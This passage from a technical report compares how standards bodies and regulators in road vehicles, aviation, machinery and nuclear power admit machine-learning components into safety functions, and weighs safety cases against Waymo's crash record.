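The third edition is close to publication. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1, 3, 5 and 7 closed on 13 November. National committees can no longer change the technical content, so the early-2027 date given by The 61508 Association looks realistic. The September 2026 publication dates in some catalogues were only plans, and they passed before voting ended. IEC's summaries already refer to the documents as "IEC 61508:2026".

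TS 22440 is further behind. The latest dated step in the catalogues is the close of the comment period on the Part 3 committee draft, on 11 April 2026. A committee draft normally needs at least one more ballot before publication.

The third edition may therefore appear before TS 22440, on which it depends. Developers of class I software could then use the new edition immediately, but it would refer those with class II components to requirements that were not yet final. Assessors might accept a draft of TS 22440 in the meantime, or they might wait. A cautious manufacturer would probably wait, because the final requirements could differ from the draft.

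### Requirements that depend on unproven methods

Critics can object that class II postpones the question of whether methods exist that achieve the necessary risk reduction. By definition, a component belongs in class II only if such methods exist, so calling a person detector "class II" assumes that they do, which supporters of the restriction doubt.

Practitioners partly support the objection. The IET says that the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those that safety standards recommend, and that developers will have to bridge the gap with alternative safety arguments. In 2024 it found no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by Anton Alexeev, a functional-safety specialist at the technology consultancy Gofore, notes that the third edition makes some provision for AI algorithms but does not go into detail. Alexeev considers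 the subject immature and suggests that it is not close to ready. He also asks how much statistical testing would be enough, which the draft scope of the third edition does not answer.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists difficulties with learned components, including the lack of a specification, limited test coverage and changes in the environment over time. It proposes measures such as careful data preparation, virtual and physical tests, monitoring in service, and an analysis of what can go wrong during training, but states that the effectiveness of additional methods varies between applications and usage levels. If the methods prove inadequate for a component, it belongs in class III, and the third edition would not cover it.

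This answer is consistent, but it depends heavily on the judgement of whoever decides the class. A manufacturer has a strong commercial reason to prefer class II, and the assessor may have no accepted measure for rejecting that choice. The worked examples in an annex to TR 5469 show how to follow the procedure, but they are not evidence that the resulting component fails on fewer than two demands in a thousand.

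Supporters of admission can reply with Ladkin's 2010 point that the tables in IEC 61508 have no demonstrable effect on software quality either, so it would be inconsistent to demand proof for new methods and accept the old ones on trust. This is a fair point about the tables, but conventional software also has decades of use in safety functions and code that an engineer can read when a method has missed something, and a neural network in a SIL 2 function has neither.

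A cautious committee could therefore start with smaller claims, such as the SIL 1-sized contribution of the detector that backs up the heat sensor. Requirements for such uses would give developers and assessors experience with class II components while a conventional sensor still caught most of the people the network missed.

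## How each sector admits or limits learned components

Each sector has had to decide which kinds of learning to allow, what evidence to require, and whether to exclude the highest integrity levels. Aviation is starting cautiously, with a draft standard that would admit learned components but not in the most critical functions. Guidance for car makers has no such limit. From January 2027, machinery builders in the EU must submit some learned safety components to an outside assessor.

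### Road vehicles: hazards without a fault

The person detector can miss someone in a rain cape even when nothing in it is broken. The car industry covers such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the situation, or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. The airbag that opened at a pothole is an example, since its software did what the specification required.

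Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, they can improve the function or restrict it, for instance by switching it off in thick fog. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios with simulation and test drives, and they stop when they judge the remaining risk acceptable. For a learned component, these unknown scenarios include whatever was missing from the training images. Engineers can use the standard to look for these gaps, but it gives them no way to confirm that they have found them all.

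ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, applies this approach to AI. A committee can issue a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address functions that are not good enough. It applies whatever the AI method or vehicle function, so it also covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, which ISO 21448 does not cover. One annex compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning, as Salay and colleagues did in 2017.

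### From a vehicle hazard to a requirement on data

ISO/PAS 8800 has no integrity scale of its own. ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who set the ASIL under ISO 26262 and allocate safety requirements to the AI system. The developers of that system then turn those requirements into more detailed ones. For a network that finds pedestrians for an emergency braking function, the work might go like this:

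1. The vehicle engineers identify the hazard that the car does not brake for a pedestrian, give it an ASIL, and require the network to detect pedestrians in time.
2. The developers define the input space, which means the speeds, lighting, weather and kinds of pedestrian that the network must handle.
3. They use a causal model to trace possible wrong outputs back to their causes. The network might miss people in dark clothing at night because the training set contains few of them.
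4. They write safety requirements for the network, with a metric and a threshold for each.
5. They write requirements for the dataset, such as a minimum number of night images with dark clothing and a maximum share of wrong labels.

The choice of metric in step 4 matters because consecutive misses are more dangerous than isolated ones. Suppose that the camera takes 30 images a second and the car travels at 50 kilometres an hour. If the network misses the pedestrian in one image and detects them in the next, the car has moved less than half a metre, which makes little difference. If it misses them in ten images in a row, the car has moved 4.6 metres. Misses come in runs because dark clothing stays dark from one image to the next, so a network that misses 5% of pedestrians per image is less safe than it would be if the misses were independent, when the chance of ten in a row would be about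 one in ten trillion. A useful requirement therefore limits how long the network may fail to detect someone, and the developers have to measure this on video rather than on separate photographs. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a classification of errors by their effect on safety, and the distinction between isolated and consecutive misses belongs there.

The dataset gets a life cycle much like that of software. Developers analyse how faults in the dataset could cause harm, set requirements for it, design and build it, verify and validate it, and maintain it afterwards. This partly restores the traceability that the V-model requires, because an assessor can trace a group of images to a hazard, though still not a parameter.

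ISO accepts that it cannot specify in detail what makes the remaining risk low enough, because applications differ too much and the technology is changing too quickly. The developer has to show this in an assurance argument for each project. No ASIL is excluded, so a manufacturer could in principle claim ASIL D for a function that depends on a trained network, if the reviewer accepts the argument. This is more permissive than setting a maximum ASIL but less predictable, since two reviewers may well disagree about how much more evidence ASIL D needs than ASIL A.

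ISO also expects developers to plan for collecting field data after sale, re-evaluating the safety argument periodically, and validating and approving any retrained network again before deploying it.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of a complete automated driving system, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. The American standard UL 4600 relies even more heavily on the safety case.

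### Aviation: assurance of the learning process

Aviation engineers trace software to requirements in much the same way as car makers, but one of their standard checks does not work for learned components. Under DO-178C, testers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that almost any input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Full coverage therefore does not show that a network has been tested thoroughly.

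In 2019, SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee to fill the gap. Its standard will have two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the standard will apply to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more trained models and the processing of their data, treated by assessors as a single unit. Existing standards will continue to apply to the aircraft systems above the constituent and to the software and hardware below it.

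Learning assurance is the process used inside the constituent. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines it as all the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle new inputs.

Engineers draw the process as a W, which is a V for the learning followed by a V for putting the result on the aircraft. A camera system that reads runway signs and tells the crew where they are might go through these steps:

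1. *Requirements.* The system engineers state what the constituent must do and where, for example read signs at up to 60 metres in daylight and rain.
2. *Data.* The developers collect and label images, check that these cover the stated conditions, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. *Training.* They build and train the model on the ground.
4. *Verification of the model.* They measure its performance on independent data and compare the result with the requirements.
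5. *Implementation.* They convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft, using DO-178C or its hardware counterpart DO-254.
6. *Integration.* They check that the converted model still performs like the trained one, and then test the whole system.

The last two steps are easy to underestimate. An aircraft computer may store each network parameter with fewer digits than the computer used for training, and the rounding can change the network's answer for a sign that was already hard to read. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers cannot verify this by checking the software alone and have to assess it once the model is integrated into its environment.

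EASA adds a demanding objective to step 4, which is to quantify how well the model generalises. If the sign reader misreads 1% of the training images, the developers have to show that its error rate on new images will exceed this by no more than, say, half a percentage point. TR 5469 leaves a gap between acceptance criteria and an acceptable risk, and such a bound would partly close it. But the bound holds only for images from the same conditions as the data, and developers do not yet have settled methods for deriving it. EASA sponsored the MLEAP research project partly to find out whether developers could derive such bounds.

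### The ceiling at level C

The draft standard covers only supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples, and does not allow the model to learn in service. Developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment puts the function above design assurance level (DAL) C. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the DAL limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

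EASA had already set the same limit for aircraft. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA says it will not initially accept applications with learned items at level A or B. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience and that nobody has an accepted means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at these levels. It promises to revisit the limit as experience grows. Developers also may not give an item inside a learned constituent a lower level than the constituent needs. Otherwise, they could split a level B constituent into several items and assign level C to the one containing the network.

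The evidence so far roughly supports this position. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper about certifying neural networks, reviews earlier work and finds that developers have shown learned systems to be compatible with conventional assurance up to DAL C in a few applications, including a runway sign classifier. It describes the standard verification methods as insufficient above that level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the joint committee, which includes regulators and works by consensus, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

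Aviation would admit learned components at DAL C, which the usual rough comparison equates with SIL 2, a level where IEC 61508 advises against them. Measured by allowed failure rate, however, DAL C corresponds only to the weak end of SIL 1. European guidance for large aeroplanes allows a failure with "major" effects, the kind that leads to DAL C, at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. An advocate of learned components in SIL 2 machinery should therefore be careful about citing aviation as a precedent.

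The draft standard and EASA's concept paper differ slightly on air traffic control. Ground systems use other scales, AL and SWAL, on which 1 is the most critical. The draft standard goes up to AL 3 and SWAL 2, but the concept paper excludes both levels. A developer could therefore follow the standard for a ground system that EASA has said it would not initially accept. EASA may remove the mismatch when it finishes its rules.

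### Autonomy as a separate limit

EASA grades learned systems by their authority as well as their criticality. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person who oversees its decisions, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human intervention. The two scales are largely independent, so a Level 1 system that only gives advice can still be safety-critical if the crew depends on that advice.

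On the second scale, the person detector would probably be a Level 3 system if it were on an aircraft, because it stops the machine without asking anyone. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), so do the general standards in EASA's first proposed rules. An aircraft equivalent of the detector would therefore have no route to approval under these documents, even if it needed only DAL C. IEC 61508 has no such limit on autonomy. In functional safety, systems are usually meant to act automatically, because people react too slowly.

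EASA also expects that engineers will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every explainability and learning assurance objective. In that case, EASA lets the applicant add protection, such as a monitor on the network's output and a conventional backup. This containment can make up for gaps in explainability or learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

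Some pilots want stricter limits. The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants people to keep sole authority over decisions. Read strictly, this position would exclude most neural networks from such uses, even those backed by a monitor.

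### Where the European rules stand

EASA turned its guidance into proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal also implements the EU's AI Act for aviation. It keeps the limit on criticality and, according to EASA statements in Halldale, does not permit continuous learning in certified environments. Developers may retrain a model on the ground and release the new version through a controlled, documented change. They must define the operating domain and show that their training, validation and test data represent it.

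None of this is binding yet. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will connect the general rules to specific fields such as aircraft design and air traffic management. That proposal was expected in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

EASA is also exploring systems beyond the present limits. In June 2026 it released a third issue of its concept paper for comment, with additions that include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). A reinforcement learning model, like the robot arm's planner in the Fraunhofer experiment, learns by trial and error, so there are no labelled examples to check it against.

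The joint standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 its committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's status page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA had worried about such a delay because it wanted the standard in time to support its rules.

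### The FAA starts from applications

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works with individual applicants first and expects to generalise later, whereas EASA writes general guidance and then applies it to projects. The principles in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) include using existing methods wherever they are adequate and starting with less critical functions. At first, the FAA plans to approve only frozen models, which it calls "learned" as opposed to "learning" AI.

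The main example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow algorithm with a small neural network. The function is DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network and the conditions for its use, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which it normally uses for questions that existing rules do not settle. The network still had to meet the normal requirements.

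This is a real approval of a method, but an easy case, because the original algorithm gives the right answer for any input. The developers therefore had a complete specification, which a person detector lacks. Collins had a good reason to train a network, which needs less computing power than the algorithm. The account comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works. The approval shows that a regulator will accept a neural network under existing rules, but it is little guide to networks that have to recognise people or runways.

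The FAA also has a more basic disagreement with the draft standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model itself and to provide evidence on each of these:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
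- what error to expect in use
- how much statistical confidence the developers have in its outputs
- how far a small change in the input changes the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Integrity claims for conventional software rest on good practice, but the FAA is asking for something closer to measurement. This is reasonable because two teams can follow the same process and train networks of very different quality. However, the reliability of an error estimate depends on how closely the test data match the real demand profile. The committee seems aware of the problem. SAE International and EUROCAE say that the draft takes a performance-based approach, with thresholds and acceptable errors, so it may differ from the FAA's request more in emphasis than in principle.

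### Machinery: an assessor without a standard

Machinery builders have had much less guidance. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5, 2021) is a short report on how machine learning affects a machine's risk assessment. It covers learning that stays within specified limits, as when a robot works out how to stack boxes of different sizes on a pallet. It excludes learning that can take the machine beyond those limits with unpredictable effects. It also excludes "safety systems with AI", including safety-related sensors, so it does not help with the person detector.

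Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but the regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It requires the same for machines that contain such systems for a safety function.

The regulation also prohibits control systems of this kind from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Containment could meet the limit on movement, with a conventional monitor that stops the machine at the edge of its space.

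It is less clear whether a frozen model has "self-evolving behaviour". A detector that adapts to new uniforms in the factory obviously does. The frozen person detector got its behaviour from machine learning but does not evolve after sale, so on a literal reading its manufacturer could avoid the outside assessment. On a broader reading, the detector is covered because its behaviour evolved during training. The regulation's recitals somewhat support the broader reading, because they justify the stricter procedure by properties such as opacity and dependence on data, which a frozen network shares. A prudent manufacturer would ask for the assessment, since losing access to the EU market would cost far more than being assessed.

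The regulation sets no maximum SIL and, unlike EASA's proposal, does not forbid learning in service. It leaves the assessor to decide whether a learned component is safe. The assessor needs criteria for that decision, but ISO/TR 22100-5 excludes the subject and TS 22440 is unfinished. For at least the first months, assessors will have to judge learned components from first principles or refuse them.

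### Nuclear power: principles for the highest class

Nuclear regulators have so far published principles rather than detailed requirements. In September 2024 the regulators of Canada, the UK and the US issued a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They would grade their scrutiny by the consequences of a failure and by how autonomously the AI operates, roughly the two scales EASA uses. The paper is not a formal regulatory position on a particular design, and it sets no safety class above which AI is forbidden.

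The highest class is probably closed to learned components for now. It contains functions such as shutting down the reactor, for which designers prefer simple equipment with completely predictable behaviour. Adelard's report for the UK regulator recommends using AI where the rest of the system can tolerate its failures, but a shutdown function is there because other things have already failed. Learned components also offer less here than on a factory floor, because conventional instruments measure temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and can usually detect danger without a component that recognises anything.

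A learned component that predicts when a pump will wear out is more likely to be admitted. If its forecast is wrong, maintenance comes too early or too late, but the conventional protection system still acts if the pump fails.

### Comparison

| Sector | Learning allowed | Evidence | Ceiling | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Any method, with new approval after retraining | Assurance argument for each project, requirements for model and data | None | ISO 21448 (2022), ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) published |
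| Aviation, joint standard | Supervised and frozen | Learning assurance | DAL C | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| Aviation, EASA | Frozen in service | Learning assurance, explainability, extra protection where needed | DAL C on aircraft | Proposed rules of November 2025 not yet final |
| Aviation, FAA | Frozen at first | Agreed case by case, with emphasis on the finished model | None fixed, first case at DAL D | Roadmap of 2024, no specific rules |
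| Machinery, EU | Frozen or self-evolving | Third-party assessment if self-evolving | None | Regulation applies from January 2027 |
| Nuclear | No general rule | Graded by consequence and autonomy | None stated, but highest class unlikely | Joint principles of 2024 |

The sectors agree most on what makes test results meaningful. Aviation regulators want frozen models, and car makers have to approve a model again after retraining it, so the version in service has always been tested. Only the EU's machinery law explicitly provides for safety components that change themselves, and it requires an outside assessor to evaluate them. Developers also have to define the operating conditions to which the test results apply. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that regulators ask what a system should *not* be used for. Both EASA and ISO expect developers to document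 where their data came from and why the data represent the operating conditions.

The sectors disagree most clearly about the highest integrity level at which learned components should be allowed. Aviation regulators approve designs before they fly, and they have preferred to wait because there is no accepted method for levels A and B. ISO wrote guidance for manufacturers who already had neural networks in their cars, and stopping at ASIL B would have left some of those functions without guidance. Neither choice rests on a measured difference in how well the networks work, although a car can usually stop at the side of the road when its software is in doubt, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

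The sectors also differ on who decides whether the evidence is good enough. In aviation the regulator decides, and for self-evolving machinery components an independent assessor will. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves more to the manufacturer's own argument and to whoever reviews it. A developer who sells the same camera and network to all three industries would have to prepare three sets of evidence, and one buyer's regulator could refuse a use that another buyer's assessor had accepted.

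## The case for judging the whole system by its safety case and record

ISO/PAS 8800 rests much of the decision on the manufacturer's own argument about the finished vehicle, and some safety engineers think this should be the general rule. An assessor would judge whether the complete system, including its sensors, monitors, maintenance and staff, is safe enough for a stated use, and standards would not grade neural networks at all. Before the system enters service, its developer would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The accident record would later help to show whether that argument was right.

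The ExamAI project proposed judging each factory system by a safety case, an argument that the safety measures chosen for that system are sufficient. This would replace the usual rules for choosing measures by SIL. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, those rules do not include machine learning among the ways to build safety functions, which limits the safety concepts available for mobile robots.

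### UL 4600

The best-known standard of this kind is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published in April 2020. It covers self-driving cars and other machines that operate without human supervision, and its third edition added driverless trucks in 2023. The first edition does not prescribe sensors, algorithms or a number of test miles. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Koopman as saying, "We're not standardizing the product."

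UL 4600 standardises the content of the safety case. The standard consists largely of lists of topics, called prompts, that developers have to consider. These range from software tools and bought-in components to maintenance, the supply chain and disposal. For a car, a prompt might cover pedestrians who crouch, lie down or wear costumes. The developers then have to show how the car copes with such people or why it will not meet them.

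According to The Robot Report, UL 4600 defines neither performance criteria nor benchmarks for road tests. In the scope clause, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, UL describes the requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and expects design teams to add to the lists. Two companies could therefore both follow UL 4600 and accept quite different risks. But each would have to write down its reasons, which IEC never did for the AI row in Table A.2.

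### AMLAS, a method for the learned part

A safety case for a whole vehicle needs a more detailed argument about each learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method for building one, which they developed at the University of York. AMLAS has six stages. For the person detector, they would go roughly like this:

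1. *Scope.* The system engineers describe the danger zone and give the developers a safety requirement from the hazard analysis: detect anyone who enters in time to stop the machine.
2. *Requirements for the model.* The developers turn this into something measurable, such as missing at most one entry in 1,000, and list the postures, clothing and lighting for which this has to hold.
3. *Data.* They specify what the images must contain, collect them, and keep separate sets for training, for their own tests and for final verification.
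4. *Training.* They train the network, test it internally and record why they chose this design over others.
5. *Verification.* People who did not train the network test it on images that its developers have not used.
6. *Deployment.* The engineers install the network, test it with the real camera and machine, and decide how the machine will react when the network makes an error or the camera is dirty.

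The steps resemble learning assurance in aviation. The main addition is a template for the argument at each stage, so that developers build the safety case along with the network instead of writing it at the end. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians, and reports that the whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence. The example shows that a team can complete every stage, but it is weak evidence that a real car would be safe, because the brake ran only in a simulator and under deliberately narrow conditions.

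### The top of a safety case for the person detector

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. For the person detector, the main claim could be that the machine will injure someone at most once in 5,000 years. It would apply to one factory, one fixed camera and one frozen version of the network. The next level might look like this:

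| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the moving parts without crossing the zone | Hazard analysis, site survey | A new maintenance hatch |
| People enter at most once in ten years | Gate records | Workers start to rely on the detector |
| The network misses at most 1 entry in 1,000 | AMLAS evidence, staged entries | Clothing or postures missing from the images |
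| The camera, wiring and relay fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000 | Failure rates, yearly tests | Skipped tests |
| The machine stops before the person reaches it | Timed stops at full speed | Worn brakes |
| Nobody changes the system without a new review | Change procedure | An unrecorded software update |

The third column follows *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, 2020), which recommends that developers look for remaining doubts, examine each one and consciously decide whether to accept it.

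Only one of the six claims concerns the network, and any of the other five could fail even if the network were perfect. Supporters of this approach therefore think an assessor learns little from a grade for the technique. However, the main claim also fails if the developer has no good evidence for the third row. Showing a miss rate of 0.001 is still difficult with a safety case, but the alternatives are easier to see. If a locked gate reduced entries to one in a century, the whole function could fail on 2% of demands, and the network could miss nearly one entry in 50. IEC 61508 permits the same trade-off, since the required SIL depends on the demand rate.

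### Waymo's record

The strongest evidence for judging systems by results comes from Waymo's driverless taxis, which use trained networks to recognise other road users. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo publishes the number of crashes and the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

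| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

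The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In most of these, someone else probably hit the Waymo car. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance.

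The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 127 million miles up to September 2025. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, report these reductions, with 95% confidence intervals:

- any injury: 82% (77% to 88%)
- an airbag opening in any vehicle: 86% (80% to 93%)
- serious or fatal injury: 90% (78% to 100%).

All of them work for Waymo, so the way they built the human baseline needs a close look.

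### How the human baseline is built

The Waymo researchers start with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways because the taxis have driven few miles on them. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, since a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population but a Waymo collision usually involves one Waymo car. Counting human drivers' crashes instead would make the taxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

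Two adjustments then raise the human rate. For crashes with any injury, Waymo adds those that people never report to the police, which are 32% of the total by a federal estimate. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The other adjustment gives more weight to the places where the taxis drive most. Scanlon and colleagues also adjust for the time of day, using traffic data from the company Inrix, because the taxis do far more of their driving late at night, when human drivers crash more often. Together, place and time make the human rate 1.41 to 1.71 times the plain average. Without the place and time adjustments, the injury reduction in that study would still be at least 69%.

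An independent study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used different methods and reached a similar conclusion. At the time, federal rules required Waymo to report even minor scrapes, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They considered this likely or possible for 22% of the crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

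The choice of baseline matters greatly in San Francisco. The Waymo figure for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The IIHS researchers covered the whole urban area and did not add unreported crashes or give extra weight to the dense districts where the taxis work. Even against this lower baseline, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was about three-quarters lower. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, give a similar result. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, and 90% fewer even compared with newer human-driven cars.

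Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample were empty when they crashed, which left fewer people to injure regardless of how well the cars drove. Airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, though, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but the counting method is unlikely to explain all of it.

### What a ban on learned components would have prevented

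Supporters of the whole-system view argue that a strict rule against learned components would have kept these cars off the road, because nobody has written conventional software that recognises cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers well enough to drive through a city. Waymo estimates that if people had driven the 271 million miles instead, they would have had 841 more crashes with injuries. A simple rule such as stopping for every obstacle would probably not have prevented most of these crashes. Nearly half of the reduction comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where a driver has to anticipate what others are about to do.

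This is a strong argument against an absolute ban, but IEC 61508 does not contain one, and ISO 26262 has no entry on AI. The argument also depends on what would replace the learned component. For a taxi, the alternative is a human driver, but for the person detector it may be a fence or a light curtain that already meets SIL 2, so showing that the detector is better than no protection isn't enough.

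Human drivers may be too low a standard even for cars, because the baseline includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider this baseline a legitimate comparison with how people actually drive, but write that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a driverless service "safe". Waymo largely agrees, and uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release and the crash record as a check afterwards.

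### Deaths, software updates and new cities

The record is weakest on deaths. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, the taxis would have been in about six fatal crashes over their 271 million miles, so few that one or two more or fewer would change the comparison considerably. Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately. The human baseline also varies greatly by place. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

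Critics also object that the record does not belong to any single system, because Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the results of all versions. The taxis have driven more than four-fifths of their miles since the end of 2024, so the average mostly describes recent versions. But a version released this week has almost no record of its own. If retraining made it worse at recognising children, for example, the change would be hidden for some time in an average that includes hundreds of millions of earlier miles. A manufacturer that relies on the record therefore also needs an argument that the new version is at least as good as the old one.

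A record from one city may not apply to another. The cities in the Waymo data have no appreciable snowfall, so the data can't be used to judge driving in snow. Little can be learned from a city's record soon after a launch. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two Waymo crashes. After 21 million miles in the city, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Insurers deal with thin local records by credibility weighting, which combines a local record with a broader one and gives the local record more weight as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this to driverless cars that move into new conditions. An insurer can use the method to set a reasonable premium, but a regulator can't use it to determine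 whether the first month in a snowy city will be safe.

The Waymo record also does not apply to other companies' cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. The system showed only 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. Waymo's record covers one company's service in a few cities, which is too little to conclude that driverless cars in general are safer than people.

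### When the developer writes the argument

Before a system enters service, it has no record, so the decision depends entirely on the safety case. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long warned that this invites confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

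The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft supports the warning. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard that probably killed them. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and this assumption made them less careful in checking the safety case.

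The 2018 death in Tempe also involved more than a failure of recognition. After Uber disabled Volvo's braking system, the last protection was a human operator, who was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to keep operators attentive, and also criticised Arizona's oversight. Ladkin adds that Uber's 40 experimental vehicles had been in 37 incidents, many of them collisions, in the previous 18 months.

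Both sides can use the Uber case. A test of the classifier alone would have missed most of what went wrong, whereas a good safety case would have required evidence that the operator would brake in time. But Uber could have written down that claim, believed it and kept driving, because nobody outside the company had to approve it. Even if UL 4600 had existed at the time, it might not have helped. According to ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard assumes operation without human supervision, so a test car that depends on an attentive operator falls outside its main scope.

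### Outside assessment, indicators and staged deployment

Supporters of safety cases answer the charge of bias with independent assessment, which UL 4600 includes. But an assessor who only reads the developer's argument may accept its assumptions. It is better if the assessor also runs their own tests, as Liu and colleagues did. They found several previously unknown dangerous situations for Autoware.Universe before any passenger was at risk.

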